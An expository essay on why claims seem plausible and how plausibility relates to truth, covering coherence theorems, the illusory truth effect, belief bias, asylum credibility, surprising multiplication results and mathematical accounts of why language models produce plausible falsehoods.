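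Philosophers have also disagreed about whether agreement between reports can support a claim when each report is worthless on its own. Lewis thought that each report had to carry at least a little weight. Laurence BonJour, who once held that beliefs are justified entirely by how well they fit together, replied in 1985 that it was enough for the reports to be independent. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that BonJour was wrong if "worthless" means that a report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, and Olsson later generalised the proof. In the odds formula, a report leaves the probability unchanged only if its ratio is 1, meaning that the report is as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times leaves them the same.

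Poston accepts the proof but doubts that it defeats BonJour. He describes seeing a curious shadow in his young son's room one night and dismissing it. The next day his son said something like "snake", and a few days later his six-year-old daughter said it too. Both children often pretended to see animals. None of the three events alone made him suspect anything, but together they led him to search the room, where he found a snake. Poston concludes that coherence can make previously irrelevant evidence relevant. This describes well how people come to notice evidence. But a child who has seen a snake is surely more likely to say "snake" than one who hasn't, so each remark probably carried some weight from the start, even if too little for a parent to act on.

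### Is the more coherent story more likely to be true?

Witnesses often report different things that fit together, for example that John was at the crime scene, that he owns a gun, and that he deposited a large sum at his bank the next day. Philosophers have tried to measure this fit, called coherence, and to show that greater coherence makes a set of reports more likely to be true.

Olsson compares two pairs of witnesses to a robbery. Both witnesses in the first pair say that Steve did it. In the second pair, one says it was Steve, Martin or David, and the other says it was Steve, John or James. If the five men are equally likely to be guilty, the chance that both statements are true is 20% for either pair, but the first pair clearly agree more closely. One way to measure agreement is to divide P(A and B) by P(A or B), which gives 1 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. The philosopher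 Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing P(A and B) by P(A) × P(B) instead, which gives 5 and about 0.56. Shogenji's measure also scores agreement higher when the witnesses agree on something more specific.

Two theorems show that no such measure can do everything its inventors hoped. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assume that the reports are independent and that all the sources are equally reliable, but neither perfect nor worthless. They then ask for a measure with these properties:

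- It depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.
- It can compare any two sets of claims, whatever their size.
- A set that is at least as coherent as another is always at least as likely to be true, other things being equal.

"Other things" here means the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that the whole set is true. Bovens and Hartmann prove that no measure has all three properties, using two sets of three claims with these prior probabilities:

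| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Let x be the chance of a report if its claim is false divided by the chance if it is true. Once sources have reported all three claims, the probability that the whole set is true is

a0 ÷ (a0 + a1x + a2x² + a3x³)

where a0 to a3 are the four probabilities in the set's row. If each report is ten times as likely when its claim is true (x = 0.1), set A has a 61% chance of being true and set B 65%. If each report is only twice as likely (x = 0.5), set A has 17% and set B 15%.

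The order changes because good sources seldom make two mistakes. With good sources, the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, which is more probable in set A. With poor sources, two false claims are a serious possibility, and this counts heavily against set B. So a coherence measure is wrong for good sources if it ranks A higher, and wrong for poor sources if it ranks B higher.

The proof in Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needs only two witnesses who report the same thing. Each witness is either completely reliable or merely guessing, and nobody knows which. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, illustrate the guessing with a police line-up. If all the suspects are equally likely to be guilty and a guesser has no bias, the chance that she picks a particular suspect equals the chance that this suspect is guilty. Let h be that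 chance and r the chance that a witness is reliable. If two independent witnesses pick the same suspect, the probability that he is guilty is

(h + r(1 − h))² ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))

For line-ups of ten and of three, the formula gives:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Ten suspects | Three suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 89% |
| 10% | 33% | 47% |

A longer line-up makes two guessers less likely to pick the same person, but it also makes each suspect less likely to be guilty. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the witnesses are. Shogenji's measure gives agreement a score of 10 in the longer line-up and 3 in the shorter one, even when the witnesses are so poor that agreement in the longer line-up is less likely to be correct. Olsson proves that any measure that gives different scores to different cases of this kind will sometimes give the higher score to the claims that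 are less likely to be true. This holds even if the witnesses are independent, each report carries some weight, and r is held fixed. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, he lets the prior probability of the claims vary.

*On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2006) offers several ways to avoid the impossibility result, one of which is to allow ties. A measure could give sets A and B the same coherence score, and do the same for all cases of perfect agreement. It would still be true that a more coherent set is always more probable, because that claim doesn't cover ties. Olsson had made the same point about Bovens and Hartmann's theorem, but he objects to using it for agreeing witnesses. Courts often hear witnesses who agree, and a measure that scores all these cases the same can't distinguish them, even though their probabilities range from 33% to 93% in the line-up table.

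Meijs and Douven suggest another way out, which is to compare only sets whose individual claims have the same prior probabilities. This would rule out comparing the line-ups, where the claim starts at 10% in one and 33% in the other, and sets A and B, whose claims have average probabilities of 28% and 42%. They knew of no counterexample under this condition but could not prove that none exists. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, likewise argues that Bovens and Hartmann's choice of conditions isn't clearly the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if philosophers hold enough things equal, coherence will track truth by definition.

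Meijs and Douven also suggest reversing the relationship, so that people use their sense of coherence to estimate probabilities. They cite the Linda experiment as a sign that people already do this. Whether it leads people to the truth would depend on what people and the world are like, and they leave that question open. Linda is not an encouraging example, since most of the participants broke the conjunction rule.

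Coherence can be a useful sign of truth, even though the theorems show that more coherence does not always mean a higher probability of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set of claims was usually also the more probable one, on almost all the established measures. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, found that on some measures, including Shogenji's, greater coherence makes it more likely that the sources are reliable, at least in the simplest case. These results concern reports from separate sources, so they do not directly apply to a text written by one author.

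### When all the parts have one author

Olsson remarks that a good novel is usually untrue but may be more coherent than reality. The novelist chose each part to fit the others, so their fit is not evidence that any of it happened. Lewis made the same comparison and added that if such coherence were evidence, unreliable witnesses could serve the truth by agreeing on a story in advance. Bovens and Hartmann treat sources that act in unison as a single source.

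The same applies to text from a language model. Suppose a model writes a short biography of a little-known chemist, giving her birthplace, university, thesis subject and a prize she won. The four details fit together well, but they would probably do so even if the first was wrong, because the model produced each one to follow those before it. They therefore count as one report rather than four, even if a reader feels that each detail supports the rest.

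Asking the model again doesn't provide independent evidence either, because a repeated answer may only reflect the same patterns from its training. Asking another company's model is better, but both models may have learned from the same mistaken web page. In that case, the second answer is closer to the copied report (47%) than to the independent one (88%). A list of winners from the organisation that awards the prize would be much stronger evidence, because it doesn't come from the model or the web page.

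A single author's coherence can be evidence of truth, and it is stronger evidence when a false account would be harder to make equally coherent. A lying witness may struggle to keep her story straight through a day of questioning, so a consistent story is some evidence that a witness is honest. Coherence is much weaker evidence when it comes from a writer who can revise at leisure, or a model that produces fluent text on any subject in seconds. Incoherence is evidence of error whoever the author is. If the biography dates the chemist's graduation before her birth, at least one of the dates is wrong.

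### Pólya on guessing

Plausibility can be useful even when it is weak evidence, because people need some way to decide what to investigate. The mathematician George Pólya defended this use of it in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), telling students, "Certainly, let us learn proving, but also let us learn guessing." Someone has to guess a theorem before anyone can prove it, although textbooks present mathematics as a series of proofs.

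One of his examples starts from a few sums: 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 3 + 7. The numbers on the right are all odd primes, so a reader might guess that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture. Checking 12 and 14 makes the guess a little more credible, but no number of successful checks would prove it.

Pólya set out patterns for this kind of reasoning. If a conjecture A implies a consequence B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. The less probable B was in itself, the more A gains in credibility. A new consequence also counts for more if it is very different from those already checked.

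Probability theory supports his view. If A implies B, then P(A | B) = P(A) ÷ P(B). If a conjecture has a 5% chance of being true, confirming a consequence that had a 90% chance raises the conjecture's probability only to 5.6%, but confirming one that had a 10% chance raises it to 50%. Passing a test, like looking plausible, is strong evidence for a conjecture only if a false one would be unlikely to do the same.

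Even a very well-supported guess can be wrong, as Pólya's own conjecture shows. It concerns the number of prime factors a whole number has, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The conjecture was that for every whole number n from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. This is true for every n up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one.

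Mathematicians can make bold guesses because they can look for a proof before relying on them. If a guess is wrong, they have usually lost only some time. A patient who takes a drug because the case for it sounded plausible may have no chance to correct the mistake. Pólya's defence is therefore strongest for guesses that somebody will test.

### Is plausibility the aim of science?

The philosopher Carlo Cellucci (2014) argues in *Knowledge, truth and plausibility* that science aims at plausibility rather than truth. His reason is that no concept of truth that philosophers have proposed provides a way to recognise it, so scientists will generally be unable to tell when they have reached a truth.

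Cellucci (2017), in *Knowledge, plausibility, and common sense*, calls a hypothesis plausible if the arguments for it are stronger than the arguments against it, given existing knowledge. This is more demanding than seeming true to someone, and he distinguishes it from both truth and probability. It is a better guide to truth than a first impression, because a serious search for objections may rule out a false hypothesis that looks right at first. If nobody has searched, though, a hypothesis can count as plausible simply because no arguments against it are known.

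Cellucci's argument doesn't rule out truth as the aim, because people often pursue goals they can never confirm they have reached. A woman writing a will, for example, can choose sensible ways to make her children secure after her death, although she won't see the result. Scientists can likewise aim at truth and use the balance of arguments as their best guide to it.

A further difficulty is that "stronger than" is ambiguous. If a strong argument is one that persuades people, a skilful advocate could make a hypothesis plausible in Cellucci's sense without learning anything about the world. The more natural reading is that a strong argument makes its conclusion more likely to be true. On that reading, scientists who aim at plausibility also aim at truth.

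Cellucci's view also makes it harder to explain why scientists look for new evidence. Doctors once had good arguments for blaming most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. If they only wanted a hypothesis that was plausible on existing knowledge, they already had one, and an experiment could only put it at risk. Cellucci could answer that scientists want their hypotheses to stay plausible as knowledge grows. But this doesn't explain why they should want knowledge to grow. The obvious reason is that the doctors might have been wrong, and they were. Most of those ulcers were caused by a bacterial infection or common painkillers.

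## Why do falsehoods seem credible and some truths incredible?

For much of the twentieth century, people who had never read a medical study were sure that stress caused stomach ulcers. They had heard it many times, often from doctors who sounded certain, and it fitted their own experience of worry. Hardly any of them could have checked it. People judge most claims this way, by whether the claim fits their beliefs, how easy it is to take in, how often they have heard it, how detailed it is, and how confident and respectable its source seems.

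These cues usually help people judge what is true. The Battle of Hastings has one correct date and many possible wrong ones, so the date someone has heard most often is probably 1066. A cue misleads when something other than truth produces it, as when a company pays to have its slogan repeated.

### Repetition

Repetition makes statements seem more credible, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the 1977 experiment in which Lynn Hasher and colleagues demonstrated it. Participants rated the validity of true and false statements, including the false statement "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they rated a mixture of old and new statements, and they rated the old ones as more valid, whether or not they were true.

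*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies of whether repetition makes statements seem truer, with 31,184 participants in total. On average, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would outscore a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

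Small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published record, and the figure of 0.37 is already corrected for this. Selective publication can't explain the effect in *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), because the journal agreed to publish this Registered Report before anyone knew the results. On a seven-point scale, its 567 participants rated repeated statements 4.52 on average and new ones 4.14. The effect was present at every delay tested, from none to a month, though it weakened with time.

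Repeating a claim makes people believe it more, but each repetition adds less than the one before. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising, but the largest increase came when people saw a statement for the second time.

The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber point out that ease and truth often go together in daily life, so people learn to rely on the connection. Ye and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which the effect reversed once participants came to associate ease with falsehood. Another theory, which could be true alongside the first, is that repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so that it fits together better in memory.

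In the experiments, at least, the feeling of truth that repetition added was almost no evidence that a statement was true. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.46 standard deviations for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ratio in the odds formula is therefore close to 1.

Knowing the truth doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists both known and unknown information among the material that repetition has made more believable. In a 2015 experiment by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, repeating false statements, such as one that called the pleated skirt Scots wear a "sari", raised their truth ratings even among people who could name the kilt when asked. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*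 found a similar pattern on a subject people have firm opinions about.

A higher rating does not necessarily mean that anyone was convinced. A person might go from certain that the sari claim is false to fairly sure, which counts as an effect but would rarely change what she tells anyone. Most of the studies also used obscure trivia, chosen so that participants would have little other basis for judging. The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, which researchers had not always chosen to be ambiguous, compared with 0.41 for standard statements. Repetition also did not reliably raise ratings of extremely implausible statements.

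What people do when they first encounter a claim makes a large difference. When participants had to judge whether each statement was true on first seeing it, the later effect was 0.10 and may have been zero. It was 0.42 when their first task had nothing to do with truth, and 0.47 when they just read or listened. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Asking whether each claim is true therefore seems to help more than knowing that some claims are false, though the benefit appears to fade after about two days.

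### Ease of reading

Repetition is only one way to make a statement easy to process. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* cites studies which found that people are also more likely to accept a claim when it is shown in a clearer colour contrast. Ease is sometimes a fair sign of quality, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But readers feel the ease without knowing its source, so they may think an argument is better just because its text is easier to read.

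Some psychologists hoped that making text harder to read would make people think more carefully. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and the students who read them in a faint, hard-to-read font made far fewer mistakes. The result became famous, but in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved. This suggests that poor print won't make readers check what they read, though it doesn't settle whether clear print makes claims seem truer, which is a separate finding.

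### Detail, confidence and standing

Someone who saw an accident can usually describe it in more detail than someone who didn't, so detail is a reasonable sign of first-hand knowledge. But details are easy to invent, and each one is another thing that could be wrong, as with Linda the feminist bank teller. Detail is better evidence when the speaker expects someone to check it. If a job applicant lies about her past work, she is more likely to be caught if she gives her former manager's name and phone number.

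Confidence makes claims credible for a similar reason. People often have some idea of how much they know, and they speak more firmly when they know more. But confidence can also come from other people. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed participants a security video and then asked them to pick out the gunman from a set of photographs that did not include him, so all 352 who picked someone were wrong. The experimenters told some of them that they had identified the suspect. These witnesses later remembered being more certain when they chose, and having a better view of the gunman, than witnesses who were told nothing. A juror who first heard them at a trial would have heard confident witnesses describe a good view of the gunman.

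A claim's credibility also depends on who makes it. Lombardi and colleagues report that readers found statements about climate change more plausible when they trusted the author, and that how certain the claims seemed also affected their judgments. Trusting experts makes sense when their reputation comes from being right, but less so when they are speaking outside their field or when the signs of expertise are easy to copy, such as a white coat in an advertisement.

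A listener can also judge the source by the claim. Lombardi and colleagues imagine a member of Party A who distrusts whatever Party B says. Because Party B wants public money for climate research, he assumes climate scientists support Party B and finds their claims less plausible. Their new findings about the climate are unlikely to change his mind, because he sees each one as more party propaganda.

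### Judging an argument by its conclusion

A claim that conflicts with many well-tested beliefs is usually wrong. If a friend says her cat weighs 90 kilos, she has probably misread the scales. Relying on prior belief here is sensible and consistent with Bayes' theorem. It is a mistake to use the same belief to answer a different question, such as whether an argument is good.

Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Assuming that canines exist, "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, even though its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid because its conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from the premises.

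Both examples come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), which tested ten relatively small language models on arguments of this kind. The table shows the share of arguments that one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, judged valid, alongside the share that people judged valid in a well-known 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard.

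| Argument | People | Model, answering at once | Model, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 56% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 71% | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% | 2% | 0% |

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The model did not do this, even when it answered immediately, but its mistakes followed the same pattern. The two studies used different arguments, so small differences between the columns mean little. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias by how much more accurate a model was when believability favored the right answer than when it favored the wrong one. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was 35 percentage points when it answered immediately and 10 when it reasoned first.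 For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, reasoning first reduced the gap from 21 points to 1.

They also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the average activations when a model was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average when it was about to answer "invalid". Adding this difference, called a direction, to the activations pushes the model towards "valid". They found a second direction in the same way, using statements that the model called true or false.

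The validity and true/false directions had a similarity of between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the researchers examined most closely, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two comparison directions, one of which separated harmless requests from harmful ones, had similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the true/false direction could reverse a model's verdict on whether an argument was valid, and doing the same with the validity direction could reverse its verdict on whether a statement was true. This is good evidence that the models confuse the two judgments internally and don't merely make similar mistakes on both. A further adjustment, designed to separate the judgments, cut Qwen2.5-32B's gap from 35 points to 7 without lowering its accuracy.

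The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the confusion comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. A model would then see few examples like the one about dogs and cats.

Bertolazzi and colleagues use "plausible" in an unusual sense, to mean factually true. This causes little trouble with their examples, because almost everyone believes that some dogs are canines. But it means we can't tell from their experiment whether the models confuse validity with truth or with seeming true. The second is perhaps more likely, because the researchers found the true/false direction from the models' own answers, including any wrong ones. A better test would use common misconceptions, such as the claim that bread stays soft longer in the fridge, because these seem true to many people but are false.

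### The plausibility gap

Whole populations can find a well-established truth hard to believe. Lombardi and colleagues use the term "plausibility gap" for the difference between what scientists and laypeople find plausible. Many people doubt that humans could change a planet's climate, or that complex life could develop from simple organisms. Young children doubt that a solid table is made of moving parts. Many people believe that the Earth is closest to the sun in summer, and find it incredible that it is farther away during the northern summer.

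The cues people use to judge plausibility explain much of this. According to Connell and Keane's model, a claim is more plausible when several things a person already knows support it, and less plausible when it is complicated or depends on guesswork. Evolution does badly on all three counts because it has little connection with daily experience, combines genetics, natural selection and immense stretches of time, and seems to rely on ancestors that nobody has seen. Personal experience can also mislead. Someone who has just lived through several blizzards may find global warming less plausible because the blizzards come readily to mind.

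Explaining the science more clearly may not be enough to make a true claim seem plausible. Lombardi and colleagues note that students can understand how human activity might warm the climate and still find it implausible, perhaps because they think people can affect only their surroundings. Many judgments of plausibility also seem to be automatic. Readers slow down at implausible phrases before they have had a chance to reason about them.

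Lombardi and colleagues therefore want students to deliberately re-evaluate their first impressions. They tried this in a 2013 study, in which seventh-grade students compared two explanations of climate change, human activity and changes in the sun's energy, and drew arrows to show which pieces of evidence supported or contradicted each one. Afterwards the students found the human explanation more plausible and knew more about the subject, and the gain in knowledge was still there six months later. Students who had an ordinary climate lesson showed no significant change.

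This exercise gave students good evidence as well as asking them to think harder, and the researchers already knew which explanation was correct. If an oil company had chosen the evidence, students who drew their arrows just as carefully might have favored the other explanation. Re-evaluation can help people follow the evidence they have more closely, but it can't make up for evidence that someone has left out.

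### True accounts in asylum hearings

Asylum applicants often have no documents or witnesses to support their claims, so officials have to decide largely on what the applicants say. Under European Union law, officials can accept statements without documents if, among other conditions, the statements are "coherent and plausible".

How plausible a claim seems depends heavily on who is judging it. Suppose an asylum seeker says he escaped from prison because a guard from his village left a door open. An official who pictures a European prison, with cameras and locked corridors, may think this absurd. Someone who knows how prisons are run in the man's country may have heard of several such escapes. In *HK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2006), the English Court of Appeal warned that inherent probability can be a dangerous guide to asylum claims, because much of the evidence concerns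 societies very different from any the tribunal knows.

Coherence is also a less reliable sign of truth than it looks. Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner (2002) twice interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia about the same events. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain and so had little reason to lie, but their accounts still changed between interviews. Details they considered peripheral were more likely to change than central ones. Among those with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, the number of discrepancies increased with the time between interviews. The study was small and nobody could check what had happened. Still, it suggests that an official who treats each discrepancy as a sign of lying will wrongly reject some honest people, especially those with severe symptoms and long gaps between interviews.

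Officials can't accept every story, because some applicants lie. But a liar can read reports about the country and invent an account that matches them, while an honest applicant can only describe what happened to her. Officials also have little chance to learn how often implausible accounts are true, because they seldom hear what became of the people they turned away.

### A multiplication method nobody expected

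Mathematicians can check claims more thoroughly than asylum officials can, but they too have to judge what is plausible until someone finds a proof. Results about multiplication have surprised them twice.

At school, children multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Two numbers with n digits each then require about n² small multiplications. People believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, writes Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, until a 23-year-old student found a better one in 1960. The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, saw that three multiplications could do the work of four. To multiply 23 by 14, the school method needs 2 × 1, 2 × 4, 3 × 1 and 3 × 4. Karatsuba's method needs only

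2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12 and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25.

Subtracting the first two results from the third gives 11, the number of tens in the middle term, so the answer is 200 + 110 + 12 = 322. For long numbers, the method repeatedly splits each number in half and applies the same trick to the halves, which saves a lot of work.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that some method could multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one. For numbers a million binary digits long, the method taught in school takes about n², or a trillion, steps, while n log n is about 20 million. Most experts believed that no method could beat n log n, although nobody had proved it.

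On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) called it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. In one of the results, an unreleased OpenAI model found a method of multiplying n-digit numbers in about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is a tiny positive number. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists κ as 1.63 × 10⁻⁵⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁸². Volunteers later raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴·³⁸, or 0.00005, and checked the algorithm in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Even with the larger κ, the formula gives only about 0.02% fewer steps than n log n for numbers a trillion digits long. The method won't make computers faster in practice, but it proves that multiplication doesn't need on the order of n log n steps.

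People believed in the limit partly because it was simple. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch calls n log n "pretty enough to be optimal" and the new bound too ugly to be. He also gives the example of finding a short route through many cities. From 1976 the best general method guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought 1.5 was the limit, but in 2020 researchers lowered the factor by 1/10³⁶.

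The other reason, that many clever people had failed to do better, was weaker evidence than it seemed. Decades of failure would have been surprising if a large improvement had been possible. But a researcher looking for a useful or elegant algorithm could easily miss one that saves almost nothing, so the failures were to be expected whether or not n log n was the limit.

Judging the new results by how easy they were to read would not have helped. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the proof felt like something "written by someone who's on psychedelics", but it came with a certificate from Lean.

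Expecting a simple answer also turned out to be right in one case that autumn. The number of steps needed to multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers, grows with the width n of the grid. Researchers write this number as roughly n^ω and look for the smallest possible ω. By August 2026 they had brought it down to 2.371177, which Gasarch thought too ugly to be the final answer. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, or 9/4. Gasarch wrote that he would think this was optimal if nobody improved on it within 23 days, and about a month later OpenAI proved that it was. But many experts had expected ω to be exactly 2, which is also a simple number, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident of it.

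## Why do language models produce plausible falsehoods?

In pretraining, a language model learns which text is probable. That depends on what people write, which is not the same as how often things happen or what is true in a particular case. For example, "I have read and agree to the terms and conditions" is very probable as text because it appears beside a tick box on countless websites. The event it describes is improbable, since hardly anyone reads the terms, but the sentence may still be true of a particular person who ticks the box.

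Readers consider what they know about a person as well as how typical an event is. They usually find "Mary was digging the hole with a shovel" easier to read than the same sentence with "fork". Once they know that Mary is a surprising person, the version with "fork" tends to be easier. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested nine language models for this reversal in *Unpredictable But Expected*. Calling Mary surprising made words like "fork" more probable, but words like "shovel" were still more probable on average in every model.

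One reason is that the probability of an odd tool is split among many tools. Suppose a model gives "shovel" 40% and divides the other 60% equally among thirty odd tools. Mary is then more likely than not to use something odd, but each odd tool gets only 2%, so the most probable sentence still has her using a shovel.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a model trained only on true sentences can still produce falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

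### Why a hard test implies false output

They set aside gibberish and consider only plausible strings, or pieces of text, each of which is either valid or an error. A wrong birthday is an error, while the right birthday and "I don't know" are valid. The training text contains only valid strings.

Now imagine a test. Half of its items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are valid. A language model can take this test because it gives every string a probability. Let |V| be the number of valid strings and |E| the number of errors. If the model gives a string a probability above 1/|E|, we count that as the answer "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

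err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- *err* is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- *err_iiv* is the share of the test it gets wrong. (The letters stand for "is it valid".)
- *|V|/|E|* is usually small, because there are more ways to be wrong than right.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text that does.

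A model can fail the test by accepting errors or by rejecting valid strings, and either failure affects what it writes. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability of more than 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears there, which explains the 2 in the formula.

Suppose instead that the model rejects valid strings that make up 30% of the training text. If δ is zero, 30% of its own output also lies below the threshold. Most of that output must be errors, because there are only |V| valid strings and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

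An unknown birthday is a good way to check the bound. Leaving out leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

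### Birthdays that appear once

We can estimate how many questions the birthdays missing from the training text will affect, even though nobody can list those birthdays. The method, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the number of facts that appear in the text exactly once.

Suppose a model's training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, the next birthday they ask about is comparable to the one we removed, so there is about a 20% chance that the training text doesn't include it.

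Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the singleton rate, written sr. It is the share of facts that the model saw once, whether or not it got them right. The model may have learned all 200 of those birthdays, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

Their Theorem 2 turns the singleton rate into a guarantee. It covers arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one correct answer and nothing about the question or the other answers helps to work it out. If N is the number of training examples and |E_c| the number of wrong answers to question c, then with at least 99% probability

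err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, min|E_c| is 364, so the second term is about 0.5%. The third term is an allowance for chance. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | None |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The guaranteed minimum error rate rises because the allowance for chance shrinks, not because more data makes a model worse. In practice, a larger body of text would probably also have a different singleton rate. The theorem also shows that with 100 million examples, some calibrated model makes errors at most 20.1% of the time. So under these assumptions, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

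The researchers' examples come from chatbots that had already gone through post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002). DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, which they attributed to Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). All three invented titles sound like dissertations by a computer scientist of his generation. The models had learned the pattern such titles follow but got this particular one wrong.

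### Facts that the model has seen

This theory doesn't easily explain why models invent references to dissertations and articles, as they are notorious for doing. An article's title usually appears in many places, such as the journal, the author's web page and other people's references, so few titles should be singletons. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, and suggest that a neural network may simply be worse than a database at storing titles. The invented references don't contradict their theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate.

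Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a reason why language models might produce plausible falsehoods. They make the task as easy as they can. The training text contains every fact and no errors, and any statement outside it counts as false. The model only has to recognise what it has seen, but its memory is limited.

A language model with limited memory is like a doorman who remembers only the first three letters of each surname on a long guest list. He will let in every guest, along with some strangers whose names begin the same way. Guo and Li prove that a model makes the best use of limited memory by making this kind of mistake, at least for facts with no pattern to them and under a standard way of scoring probabilities. The best model is confident of every fact and equally confident of some falsehoods. It would use its memory less well if it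 forgot a few facts or was slightly unsure of everything.

They also calculate how much memory accuracy requires. When facts are very rare among plausible statements, a model that recognises every fact and accepts a share ε of the falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. A model that accepts 1% of falsehoods needs 6.6 bits per fact, and one that accepts 0.1% needs 10. If falsehoods outnumber facts by 1,000 to 1, a model that accepts 1% of falsehoods still accepts ten for every fact, for the same reason that false alarms outnumbered real cases of the rare disease.

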